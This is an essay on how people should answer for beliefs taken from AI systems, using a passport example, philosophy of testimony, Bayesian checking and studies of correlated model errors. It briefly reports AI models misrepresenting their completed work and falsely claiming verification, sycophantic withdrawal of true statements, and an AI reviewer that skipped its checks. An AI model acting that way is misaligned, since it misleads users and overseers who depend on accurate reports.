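# Human responsibility for checking what AI says

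## What does relying on an AI answer commit a person to?

Epistemic responsibility means being answerable for how one forms, holds and passes on beliefs, including whether one checked them well enough. Philosophers have discussed the idea since the nineteenth century, mostly in relation to information from other people. It now applies to everyday life because people take facts, arguments and references from AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose answers are often right and sometimes wrong but sound equally confident either way.

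Suppose Ruth asks an AI system how long her passport must stay valid for a trip abroad. It replies, briefly and fluently, that she needs three months' validity after the date of arrival, and it links to the country's foreign ministry. She does not open the link. Her passport has nine months left, so she books a flight. She passes the figure on to her brother, who is going too and has four months left on his passport. He decides to renew it after the holiday. At the airport, the airline refuses to board him because the country requires six months.

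### Believing, acting and asserting

Ruth first believed the answer. Before she acted on it, a mistake would have done little harm, and a clear reply with a ministry link was at least some evidence. Then she acted on it by paying for a flight. An error could now cost her money, but she was the one running the risk and could judge it for herself. Finally she asserted it to her brother, and from then on an error could harm somebody else. He also had less to go on than she did, because he had only her word, without the link and without knowing that software had produced the answer. By stating it flatly, she implied that her word was good enough to plan on.

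So the same claim requires more care at each step, first because more is at stake and then because the person a mistake would harm cannot see the evidence. The three acts can also occur separately. Ruth could have renewed her passport to be safe without believing anything. She could have told her brother that she got the three-month figure from an AI system and had not looked it up. That would have committed her to much less, and he would have known that the figure still needed checking.

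Epistemic responsibility differs from having caused harm. Many things caused the missed flight, including the reply, Ruth's remark, the six-month rule and her brother's decision to wait. A cause need not involve any fault; a stopped clock can make someone miss a plane. Epistemic responsibility concerns Ruth's conduct in believing the figure and passing it on. She could have opened the link in front of her in a minute, but she didn't. Moral responsibility also concerns whether she wronged her brother, which depends on what she owed him and what she could foresee. Legal liability depends on institutions. A court would be very unlikely to make Ruth pay for the ticket, but it might make a travel agent pay for giving the same advice for a fee, and some legal rules hold people liable even when they took every care. How to divide blame among users, employers and AI developers is a separate dispute.

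### Where the idea comes from

The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford gave the classic statement in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner suspects that his old emigrant ship is unsound. He talks himself out of the doubt by dwelling on its past voyages and on Providence, watches it sail, sincerely believing it is safe, and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford argues that the shipowner's sincerity does not excuse him, because he had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him", and that a safe voyage would not have made him innocent. By that test, Ruth's trouble-free flight does not clear her either. She trusted the figure without opening the link, and the mistake did her no harm only because her passport had nine months left.

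Clifford agrees that the shipowner was wrong to send the ship out, since even a man who feels certain can choose to have it examined. But he denies that the belief was the shipowner's own affair, because someone who already holds a belief cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in doubt, and because beliefs spread through talk and other people come to rely on them. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He applies this even to people who are too busy to study a question, who he thinks should then hold no belief about it.

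According to Bivona's *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*, a version of the essay presented to the Metaphysical Society drew sharp criticism from Matthew Arnold, among others, and twenty years later helped to prompt William James's "Will to Believe". James complained that a rule designed only to avoid error also makes people miss truths. Taken literally, the maxim does look impossible to live by, since nobody can test more than a small part of what they believe. Clifford saw this, and later in the essay he accepts a chemist's word about a reaction, provided there is reason to think that the chemist is honest, had the means of finding out and used them with judgement. Honesty is hard to assess in software, but the question about means carries over well. Ruth could have asked whether the system had fetched the ministry's page or had produced the figure from its training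 alone.

The term owes much to *Epistemic Responsibility*, by the Canadian philosopher Lorraine Code (2020; first published in 1987). Code describes an obligation to "know well" and shifts attention from finished beliefs to the process of knowing, which takes place among people of differing authority in particular social settings. The shipowner's case involves judging one belief, but Code's approach also covers habits, such as whether Ruth usually opens the link and whether her family has come to rely on her doing so.

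### Dependence, shared work and verification

Epistemic dependence means believing something on the word of someone or something else, without having the evidence oneself. Ruth depended on the AI system, and her brother depended on Ruth without knowing that she had relied on the system. Such dependence is not a fault in itself, since everyone who reads a timetable relies on it in the same way. It is part of what philosophers call the division of epistemic labour, in which several people, or people and machines, share the work of finding, checking and understanding things. In Ruth's case, nobody checked what the system found, though her brother had good reason to think somebody had.

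A person can also skip necessary work when the AI's facts are right. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, imagine a graduate student who has a language model draft the argument of a review article, polishes the wording and submits it. The text reads well, but she struggles when someone later asks her to defend its core argument. They say she has lost epistemic agency, the capacity to direct and validate one's own knowledge-making and to take responsibility for it. They see little harm in handing over routine work, but think it is dangerous to hand over reasoning and judgment. Their framework is about learning and its predictions still need testing, but the example is useful here because every sentence in the article might be true and the student would still be in no position to answer for it.

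Verification is deliberately testing a claim against evidence from outside the answer, such as the rule on the ministry's own page. Deciding that three months sounds about right is not verification, and neither is asking the system whether it is sure. If the answer says that the system has checked something, that is just another claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's leading models, includes a test for misleading final reports on coding tasks, including false claims of verification. On tasks that OpenAI chose to provoke such behaviour, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

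People disagree about how far verification should go. In the essay *Epistemic Responsibility*, the philosopher Dan Lloyd (2025) proposes that a person should check every factual claim from an AI system that is used in academic writing. The checker would confirm at least that the bibliographic details are correct, that the cited sources support the claims, and that the text neither copies nor closely paraphrases other work. The published paper would then name the checker and give contact details. This procedure would be excessive for a dinner conversation, but it includes the check Ruth skipped, which was whether the source supported the claim.

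### How a language model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. It breaks the text it receives into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, with billions of numerical settings that it acquired in training, then computes a probability for every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. The program picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole answer with tokens w₁, w₂, … to a question q is therefore a product:

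P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × P(w₃ | q, w₁, w₂) × …

No term in this product represents whether a statement is true. True statements often score well because the training text contains many of them, but the program generates "three months" and "six months" by the same procedure, without looking either up in a table of facts.

Developers also give models further training. OpenAI describes using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, to get models to write out a long chain of thought before they reply, try different strategies and recognise mistakes. This removes many errors. However, the chain of thought is also generated text, and a model's training data ends at a cut-off date.

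Many AI systems retrieve documents before they answer. Software turns the question into a search, fetches web pages or files, and adds passages from them to the text that the model continues. The answer can then draw on a page written yesterday and link to it. This makes checking far easier because the reader can open the source, but the source may not support the claim. The search may return a page about the wrong country, or the model may write the claim from its training and attach a link to a page that is only on the same subject.

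A confabulation is a fluent, confident statement by an AI system that has no basis in fact or in the source it names. "Hallucination" is the more common word, but researchers use it loosely. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, and only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. They would reserve it for confident errors, which give the reader no cue to check. They also use "confabulation" more narrowly than most people do, for errors that persist however one rewords the question. If some rewording brings out the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. Because some errors persist through rewording, getting the same answer to five versions of a question does not show that the answer is right.

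The word "confabulation" comes from medicine, where it describes patients with brain damage who fill gaps in memory with false stories and have no wish to deceive. Lying requires an intention to mislead, as when a travel agent who knows the six-month rule quotes three months to close a sale. Information can also be outdated. If the ministry had asked for three months until last spring, Ruth's figure would once have been correct, and the remedy would be a newer source. Or the system might have misread an accurate page, say by taking the figure from the row for another nationality. Misreading can be hard to distinguish from confabulation, since in neither case does the named source support the claim. In all these cases Ruth would have received the same sentence, and she could not have told from its wording which kind of error it contained.

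### Relying too much and too little

Suppose Ruth's brother had said at dinner that he remembered a six-month rule, and she had dismissed this because the AI system had given her a figure. That would be automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, where researchers distinguish between following a wrong suggestion and missing a problem because the system raised no alarm.

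The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A good record doesn't prove that someone is doing this, because a person who accepts every answer from a system that is right nineteen times in twenty will be right just as often without catching any of the errors. Rejecting every answer avoids the one bad answer but also discards the nineteen good ones.

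### How accurate the systems are in late 2026

Leading AI systems now answer many kinds of question more accurately than most people would, and some of their best-known faults have become less common. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. In 2023, 55 per cent of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models rarely invent a reference, though some still do. A person who learned in 2023 to check that cited works exist may now miss most wrong answers with that check.

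AI models still make errors of fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests factual recall in fields including law, health, business and software. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68 per cent of all questions correctly. Its net score, which adds right answers, subtracts wrong ones and ignores refusals, was 46, which implies that it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one only 11 per cent of the time, and otherwise declined or answered in part. Artificial Analysis calls this 11 per cent a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. The two figures imply that Gemini answered roughly 59 per cent of all questions correctly and 5 per cent wrongly,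 so it is safer to take at its word than Claude, even though it gave fewer right answers.

These questions are hard, and the company has removed those that models found too easy, so everyday error rates should be lower. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 models of 2025, shows error rates on ordinary ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on. The reasoning version of GPT-5 got 4.5 per cent of its factual claims wrong, against 12.9 per cent for the older GPT-4o. It made about seven correct claims per response, so there was roughly one wrong claim in every three responses, though fewer than one response in twenty contained a major error.

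The wording of an answer is a poor guide to which claims those are. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five openly downloadable models. These models are weaker than the leading systems and were run with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. Of the 471 answers they did give, only 27 mentioned the missing detail or stated what the model had assumed. Ruth's question also lacked a key detail, the traveller's nationality. Entry rules often depend on it, but the reply did not mention any nationality.

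## What does it mean to treat an AI answer as a hypothesis?

Ruth took the AI's reply about her passport as she would a remark from a friend who knew the country. She could instead have read it like a thermometer, or treated it as a suggestion to test. A friend has to be knowledgeable and honest, and a thermometer has to respond consistently to temperature, but a suggestion only has to be worth testing. Philosophers who write about AI have mostly argued over whether its answers count as testimony (their word for being told something) or as instrument readings.

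### Taking an answer as testimony

In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) gives the example of a student who says they come from Vermont. He believes the student because he assumes that they know where they come from and are being sincere. Philosophers usually call these conditions competence and sincerity. Magnus argues that a chatbot meets neither because it has no beliefs in the usual sense, while knowledge requires belief and sincerity requires that what one says could differ from what one believes.

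In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) reaches the same conclusion from one modest requirement, that a trustworthy informant presents what they believe to be true. He borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because her job demands it. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but Pritchard thinks they would feel betrayed if they learned that she didn't believe it. He thinks a language model cannot even be insincere, because it does not understand its output and so can neither believe nor disbelieve it. He admits that some researchers dispute his claim that language models lack understanding.

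Lackey herself used the teacher example to argue that a speaker can give testimony without believing it. If she is right, a lack of belief does not by itself stop people from learning from software. The belief condition gives Ruth a reason not to feel betrayed by an AI system, but it doesn't settle whether she can learn the passport rule from one.

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, look for a middle position. They ask why a gate announcement over an airport loudspeaker should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since passengers understand and learn from both in the same way. They call the computer's version quasi-testimony. A machine's linguistic output is quasi-testimony in a given context if the machine was designed to produce it in a way that feels sufficiently like testimony to the user, and if the output conforms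 to a norm sufficiently like the one that would govern a human speaker in that context. At the airport, the norm is to announce the right gate.

Fricker (2023), in the talk *Real and Fake Testimony*, calls the output of systems like ChatGPT "fake testimony". But in earlier work that Freiman and Miller quote, she accepts that a passenger who discovers that an airport announcement is automated still has good reason to believe it, because it passes on knowledge. A language model differs from the announcement system because somebody at the airport knows the gate, whereas nobody need ever have known, or even believed, that Ruth's destination required three months.

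Freiman and Miller also list ways machines differed from human speakers when the two were writing. Machines were not playful, and they kept to scripts and narrow contexts, neither of which is true of today's chatbots. Machines also made different errors. An automatic payment system once charged a driver 81 billion US dollars for a tank of petrol, a mistake that no human cashier would make. An error like that is easy to notice, but "three months" is harder to catch because a mistaken friend might say the same thing.

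Other writers think testimony requires somebody who stands behind the claim. The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* describes public assertion as staking some reputation on what one says. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's assertions can justify a belief only where people accept responsibility for them. An airport, for example, accepts responsibility for its gate announcements. A thermometer's maker vouches for the thermometer in general, but not for a particular reading. An AI developer's position looks more like the thermometer maker's.

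### Taking an answer as an instrument reading

If the reply is a reading, Ruth's reliance on it is only as good as her grounds for relying on the instrument, such as its track record. For ordinary instruments, those grounds come largely from calibration, which Freiman and Miller describe using early thermometers. Water and mercury thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists used theory to identify possible causes of the discrepancy, adjusted the instruments until they agreed as far as possible, and used the best ones as the standard for the next generation. Even the standard second comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, none of which is exactly right. Calibration therefore requires a defined quantity, several instruments that measure it, a theory of why they might disagree, and continual maintenance.

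An inaccurate instrument can still be useful if its error is stable and the user knows how to correct for it. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) gives the example of a clock that always runs ten minutes fast, which is enough to tell the time for anyone who knows about the ten minutes. A clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast is useless. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into Japanese with a word for losing a contest or a lawsuit. Someone who knows about this tendency can correct the word each time, and because millions of people use the same system, they can tell one another about its recurring errors.

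This works for a narrow task that somebody repeats often, but much less well for open-ended answers. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, contrast older systems that make bounded predictions with generative ones that produce claims, summaries and explanations. They say a generative system may do well on one task and fail on a similar one. Magnus doubts that any single percentage could describe a chatbot's reliability, since the rate varies with the model, the topic and the wording of the prompt. Developers also change the systems between conversations, and when a notorious wrong answer disappears, they may have fixed only that answer.

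Benchmarks such as the one by Artificial Analysis provide a partial calibration by giving error rates for hard questions in named fields. But Ruth can't work out from those rates how often a system gets this country's passport rules wrong, and she has no simple correction to apply, like subtracting ten minutes.

### Pritchard's argument from safety

Pritchard accepts that generative AI gives accurate results with high probability. He argues that it is untrustworthy anyway, even in the sense in which people trust cars and parachutes:

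1. Trust involves reliance, and relying on something is appropriate only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur.
2. A high rate of success does not guarantee safety.
3. Generative AI is an unsafe source, because it could easily give a false answer.
4. Knowledge also requires safety: a person knows something only if their belief, formed in the way they formed it, could not easily have been false.
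5. So generative AI is untrustworthy, and a belief that rests on nothing but its word is not knowledge.

To show that reliance requires safety, Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99 per cent of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail at every pull. Nobody should jump with it, but one failure in a hundred is unacceptable in a parachute whatever the cause, so the example does not separate safety from probability. A better test would compare two parachutes that each fail once in a million jumps, one of which nearly jams every time. That one still seems worse, but perhaps only because a slightly colder day might raise its failure rate. Pritchard also includes a golfer's weather app among his examples of trusted objects. Tomorrow's forecast could easily be wrong, yet a golfer can sensibly rely on it, so how much safety reliance requires seems to depend on what is at stake.

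The claim that a high success rate does not guarantee safety is better supported. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost will almost always be right, but they don't know that it has lost, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. They can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a related gap in language models, which can take a correct action but explain it incorrectly. Following the philosopher Ernest Sosa, it calls such outputs accurate but not apt, because their success does not come from competence. A correct answer of this kind is weak evidence that the next one will be correct.

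Pritchard argues that generative AI is unsafe because it invents facts and sources, and because image-describing systems can fail after pixel changes too subtle for the human eye. He adds that a chatbot usually withdraws a false statement as soon as the user objects. He takes this as a sign of "epistemic indifference", a phrase from Johan Fredrikzon, because a liar would be more likely to defend the statement. Another explanation is sycophancy, which Schneider (2025), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, describes as a tendency to match what users believe, one that training on human feedback can encourage. A sycophantic model may withdraw a true statement as quickly as a false one.

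"Generative AI" is also a very broad category. A leading model will almost certainly name Paris as the capital of France however the question is worded, so an error is a remote possibility. An error is more likely with a small country's entry rules, which change and which web pages may report inconsistently. Whether a belief like Ruth's is safe therefore depends on how narrowly we describe the way she formed it, as "asking an AI system" or as "asking this system, with web search on, about this kind of rule". Epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem, and have long argued over it. Pritchard could reply that Ruth can't tell which kind of question hers is, because the AI would answer both in the same confident prose. This is a strong reply to anyone who trusts every AI answer equally.

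Many epistemologists accept that knowledge requires safety, but Stephen Hetherington, in an exchange Pritchard cites, argues that knowledge can include luck. A belief that falls short of knowledge may still be good enough to act on, as when Ruth picks a restaurant.

### The reliabilist reply

Pritchard's paper came out in August 2026 and seems to have drawn no published reply so far, but an older theory suggests one. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer can explain the process. In Schneider's example, a person knows that there is an espresso cup in their hand without knowing how vision works. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of AI in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google. They hold that an AI doesn't need to understand truth as long as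 it reliably tracks it. On this view, an AI's indifference to truth is not an objection in itself, since an eye has no concern for truth either.

Schneider concluded that the chatbots of 2024 failed this standard because they hallucinated and because nobody could see how they reached their answers. The first reason has weakened as the systems have improved. The second is odd on reliabilist terms, as the espresso cup example shows. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that knowledge requires reliability but argues that reflective knowledge requires more, including correct reasoning through explicit arguments. The graduate student who could not defend her own review article lacked reflective knowledge, however reliable her language model was.

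Reliabilists can accept safety. Iizuka notes that Sosa understands reliability as safety, and Pritchard says that his contrast applies only to purely statistical reliability. Much of the disagreement then depends on the empirical question of whether a given system would still have answered correctly if the wording or the search results had been slightly different.

Human testimony does not obviously pass Pritchard's test. Freiman and Miller object to Sosa that people say many false things, so if testimony gave knowledge only by being generally reliable, it would give none. Ruth's brother trusted her when she could easily have been wrong, and she was. Pritchard replies that human experts err through confusion or deceit, and that a confused expert is at least trying to be accurate. But safety concerns how easily an error could occur, so the speaker's motives matter only if they affect that.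 Pritchard's example of a safe human source is a newspaper that goes to great lengths to print the right lottery numbers. A rumour about the same numbers would fail his test. Passing therefore depends more on whether somebody has checked the source than on whether the source is a person or a machine.

Pritchard comes close to this view when he allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they combine it with independent support. Independent support helps in the same way as a skydiver's reserve parachute, which makes a safe landing much more secure because either parachute is enough.

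### What the hypothesis stance asks

Strasser writes in *Why a careless use of AI tools may contribute to an epistemological crisis* that language models "deliver tenable and untenable hypotheses". A hypothesis can come from anywhere, even a dream, because its credibility depends on how it performs when tested. Someone who treats an AI answer as a hypothesis does not have to decide whether the system is sincere or well calibrated.

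Suppose Ruth plans another trip a year later. An AI system tells her that she can stay for 90 days without a visa, that her passport must be valid for six months after arrival, and that it needs two blank pages. She first suspends judgement, which means she neither believes nor disbelieves the answer until she has enough evidence. She can still think it is probably right. Then she splits the answer into separate claims, since one sentence can contain both true and false ones. As she does this, she notices an unstated assumption that these rules apply to her nationality.

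For each claim, she asks what she would see if it were false and checks for that, rather than looking for support. If she searched for "six-month passport rule", she would find plenty of pages about countries that have one, whether or not her destination was among them. The ministry's page for her nationality would look different if the claim were false, so she checks that page. She then writes down what she found and what she has not tested.

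| Claim | What she would find if it were false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The rules apply to her nationality | Different rules under her country's name | Passed |
| The passport needs six months' validity after arrival | Another period, or one that runs from departure | Passed |
| She can stay 90 days without a visa | A shorter limit or a visa requirement | Failed: the page gives 30 days |
| The passport needs two blank pages | Another number, or no such rule | Not tested |

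The procedure only works on claims specific enough to be proved wrong. If the system had replied that entry rules are usually flexible, Ruth would have had nothing to look up. Marchal and colleagues list falsifiability among the properties a trustworthy AI agent must have. Karnatak and colleagues add that citations alone are not enough, because users must also be able to tell whether a source supports the specific claim and challenge the answer if it doesn't.

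### How far one check moves the probability

Suppose claims of this kind from this system are true 90 per cent of the time. Ruth's check is good but imperfect. True claims pass it 95 per cent of the time, and the rest fail because she misreads the page or the page is wrong. False claims pass 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because the page repeats the same outdated rule. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a claim is true after it passes:

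P(true | pass) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.855 / 0.865 ≈ 0.988

After it fails, the probability is:

P(true | fail) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.045 / 0.135 ≈ 0.33

Out of 1,000 such claims, 865 would pass, and 10 of those would be false. So the risk of error in the six-month rule falls from one in ten to about one in 87. The 90-day claim failed, but it still has a one-in-three chance of being true, because nearly all the claims were true and a few true claims always fail the check. Ruth should go back to suspending judgement and ask the embassy, rather than simply swap 90 days for 30. If the embassy confirms 90 days, and its errors are independent of the ministry page's and equally rare, the probability rises to about 0.83, still lower than before she checked anything.

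The value of a pass depends heavily on how often false claims also pass. If 90 per cent of false claims passed the check, as they might if Ruth only asked herself whether the answer sounded right, a pass would raise the probability that the answer is correct only from 0.90 to about 0.905.

Iizuka uses the same theorem to show that even a poor source can be useful. If a chatbot is right 60 per cent of the time, and its user correctly tells true statements from false ones 90 per cent of the time, about 93 per cent of the statements the user believes will be true. But he doubts that people can judge AI statements this well, because their ability to do so developed for judging human speakers, and AI systems may not give the same signs when they are wrong.

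### Accepting a claim without believing it

Ruth has not tested the claim about blank pages, but she can still plan around it. Accepting a claim for a purpose means using it as a premise in a particular task, while believing it means taking it to be true whatever the task. People can decide to accept a claim and drop it when the task ends, but they usually cannot decide to believe one. The creationist teacher, for example, accepts evolution when she teaches it but does not believe it. Ruth's passport has ten blank pages, so she can accept the two-page rule at no risk and never find out whether it exists.

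Acceptance becomes risky when other things start to depend on it. Ruth might sketch a 60-day itinerary on the assumption that the 90-day limit is right, which does no harm while it is only a sketch. Then she books hotels, and her brother arranges two months off work. She now has what one could call a verification debt, which is undone checking of a claim that later claims or decisions already depend on. She can see from her written record that the 90-day claim failed its only check, so she can tell her brother that she is planning on 90 days but has not confirmed it.

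### Can anyone live like this?

One objection is that nobody could treat everything as a hypothesis. Trust is valuable largely because it saves thought. Magnus cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who describes trust in objects as an unquestioning attitude, a disposition not to deliberate. People who deliberated about every clock and road sign would get little done. William James made a similar objection to Clifford.

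Treating an AI answer as a hypothesis means not regarding it as settled until someone has tested it, and most answers never need testing. If Ruth asks out of curiosity how old a castle is, she can think "probably fourteenth century" and leave it there. Checking starts to matter when she is about to act on a claim or pass it on. When a check is worth the effort is a separate question, and so is whether people should simply defer to a system that knows far more than they do.

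People who treat AI answers as hypotheses can still rely on ordinary trust. When an online shop lists a product as out of stock, Magnus believes it and acts on it without checking. The listing covers one narrow kind of fact, and a mistake would do him little harm. An AI system answers questions about passports and medicines in the same window and the same tone, so a good answer to one question may not justify confidence in its answer to another.

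A harder problem is that testing takes knowledge. Strasser observes that beginners often lack the expertise to verify what an AI tells them, and they are also the people most likely to need its help. Ruth could read a ministry's website, but she could not have tested an answer about the wiring in her house. In such cases a person can suspend judgement, and either ask someone who can test the answer or act in a way that does no harm if it is wrong.

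## How much checking is enough?

Before her second trip, Ruth spent a few minutes on the ministry's website and found that one of the AI system's claims was probably wrong. She could also have telephoned the embassy about the blank pages, or paid somebody to go through the whole list. A simple way to decide is to compare the cost of a check with the loss it would prevent on average. A claim is worth checking when

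p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, L is the loss if someone uses it when it is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches the error, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose an AI system tells Ruth that she needs no visa, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it is wrong. If border officials turned her away, she would lose $2,000 in flights and hotels. An agency offers to look up the rule for $30, and it would catch an error 80 per cent of the time. The check is worth 0.05 × $2,000 × 0.8 = $80, so she should pay for it. If the chance of an error were 0.5 per cent, the check would be worth only $8, and she should not pay for it. She would break even if the chance of an error were about 1.9 per cent.

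Lijo (2026) uses similar reasoning in *Counting the Bandages* to work out, minute by minute, how long people should go on checking. In one example, each AI draft contains at most one serious error, which takes a reader five minutes on average to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to put right if the draft goes out. Another minute of checking saves more time on average than it takes until the share of drafts with an undiscovered error falls to 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 per cent. If 10 per cent of drafts start with an error, the reader should check each one for about 12 minutes. With a better model that gets 1 per cent wrong, 50 seconds is enough. In both cases 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with an error, because the reader spends less time checking the better model's drafts. Making errors easier to find, for instance by linking each figure to the line it came from, would let fewer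 of them through. The exact numbers depend on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly readers find errors.

### What the rule leaves out

Ruth can roughly estimate L and c, but she rarely knows p. Benchmarks give error rates for other questions, and her own impression of an answer is a poor guide to p. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 per cent of participants said they always verified what AI systems told them, and 51 per cent said they did so selectively. Participants were more likely to check when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed illogical. It makes sense to check more when a mistake would matter more, but a wrong answer can seem logical.

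An AI system could display its own estimate of p, but people may misread it. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight users mock-ups of chatbots with confidence ratings. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions with AI answers. Participants who saw an uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning searched the web less and opened fewer links than those who saw no scores. They seem to have relied on the scores instead of using them to decide where to check.

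When p is uncertain, guessing too high is usually safer. In Lijo's example, a reader who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but loses 33 minutes overall, once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. A reader who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are wastes only about seven minutes.

Lijo also tested over-trust on an AI reviewer, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer could look up figures in company filings before passing a draft. When Lijo told it that 3 per cent of drafts contained an error, although 30 per cent did, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews and let a wrong figure through in nine. When told the true rate, it let none through. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the 3 per cent figure unverified and then checked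 nothing.

The rule also goes wrong if the checker counts only their own losses. Ruth's brother missed his flight because of the mistake about passport validity, so L has to include his loss as well as hers. A claim that she posts online could harm many more people. Institutions can make the checker bear some of this loss. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers keep checking AI-written briefs because penalties have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it. The rule also uses averages, so it treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 million like a certain loss of $2,000. Most people would pay more than $2,000 to avoid that risk of ruin.

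Some duties to check apply even when errors are rare or checking is expensive. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, argue that researchers may present a claim as warranted only if a human-controlled process has verified it and an identifiable person takes responsibility for it. This applies whether a person or a language model produced the claim, so a model's low error rate does not exempt its claims. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a similar duty for lawyers, who may not rely on an output without any verification or review. If an output is expensive to verify, a lawyer can decline the task, work without the tool, use it only for parts she can check, or redo the work herself. She can also check what she can and accept the remaining risk, though she may then be liable for errors.

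These duties set a minimum, but how much checking to do beyond it still varies. Stoyanov and Ilieva ask for checks suited to the claim, and how much a lawyer must check depends on the task and the tool. Once professionals have met these duties, the cost rule can help them decide which claims deserve the most time.

### Whether a check is independent

The value of a check depends heavily on d, which is low if the check tends to go wrong in the same way as the answer. An independent check is one whose errors are not likely to coincide with the answer's errors. Ruth's check of the ministry's page let through only 10 per cent of false claims, so a pass raised the probability from 0.90 to 0.988. Suppose she had asked the same model again instead, and 80 per cent of false claims had passed:

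P(true | pass) = (0.90 × 0.95) / (0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.855 / 0.935 ≈ 0.914

Asking an AI to confirm its own claim is barely better than not checking, and asking five times may add nothing more. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an error learned in training turns up in every sample. Repetition would help more if each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of catching a false claim, because only about a third of false claims would then survive all five. Lawyers have made the mistake of asking a chatbot to confirm its own citations.

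Asking a model to check the facts in a question can reveal problems that it misses when asked for an answer. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested a model on tax questions with contradictory facts. When asked to solve a question, the model did the calculation despite the contradiction and gave a confident answer, but it reported the contradiction when asked to check the same facts. Checking works here because the contradiction is in the question. It wouldn't reveal a false rule that the model had learned.

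A different model is a better check than the model that wrote the answer, though how much better depends on the subject. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition mathematics problems. The model's most frequent answer was right on 11 problems, using its own scores to choose a solution gave the right answer on nine, and the most common answer among models from several developers was right on 17. Wrong answers in mathematics tend to differ between models, so agreement is good evidence that an answer is right. On graduate-level science questions, where models share more misconceptions, the panel's advantage over the single model's most frequent answer was small enough to be due to chance.

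Models share many errors on factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

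Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found even more overlap among 15 models. On multiple-choice questions, the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the others often outvoted it. The models had no web access, and a few of the hardest questions were faulty or depended on a document they did not have, which may have inflated the overlap somewhat.

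Forecasting shows the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The gap is large, although the human figure comes from other research and an event that surprises everyone will make any group's errors correlate.

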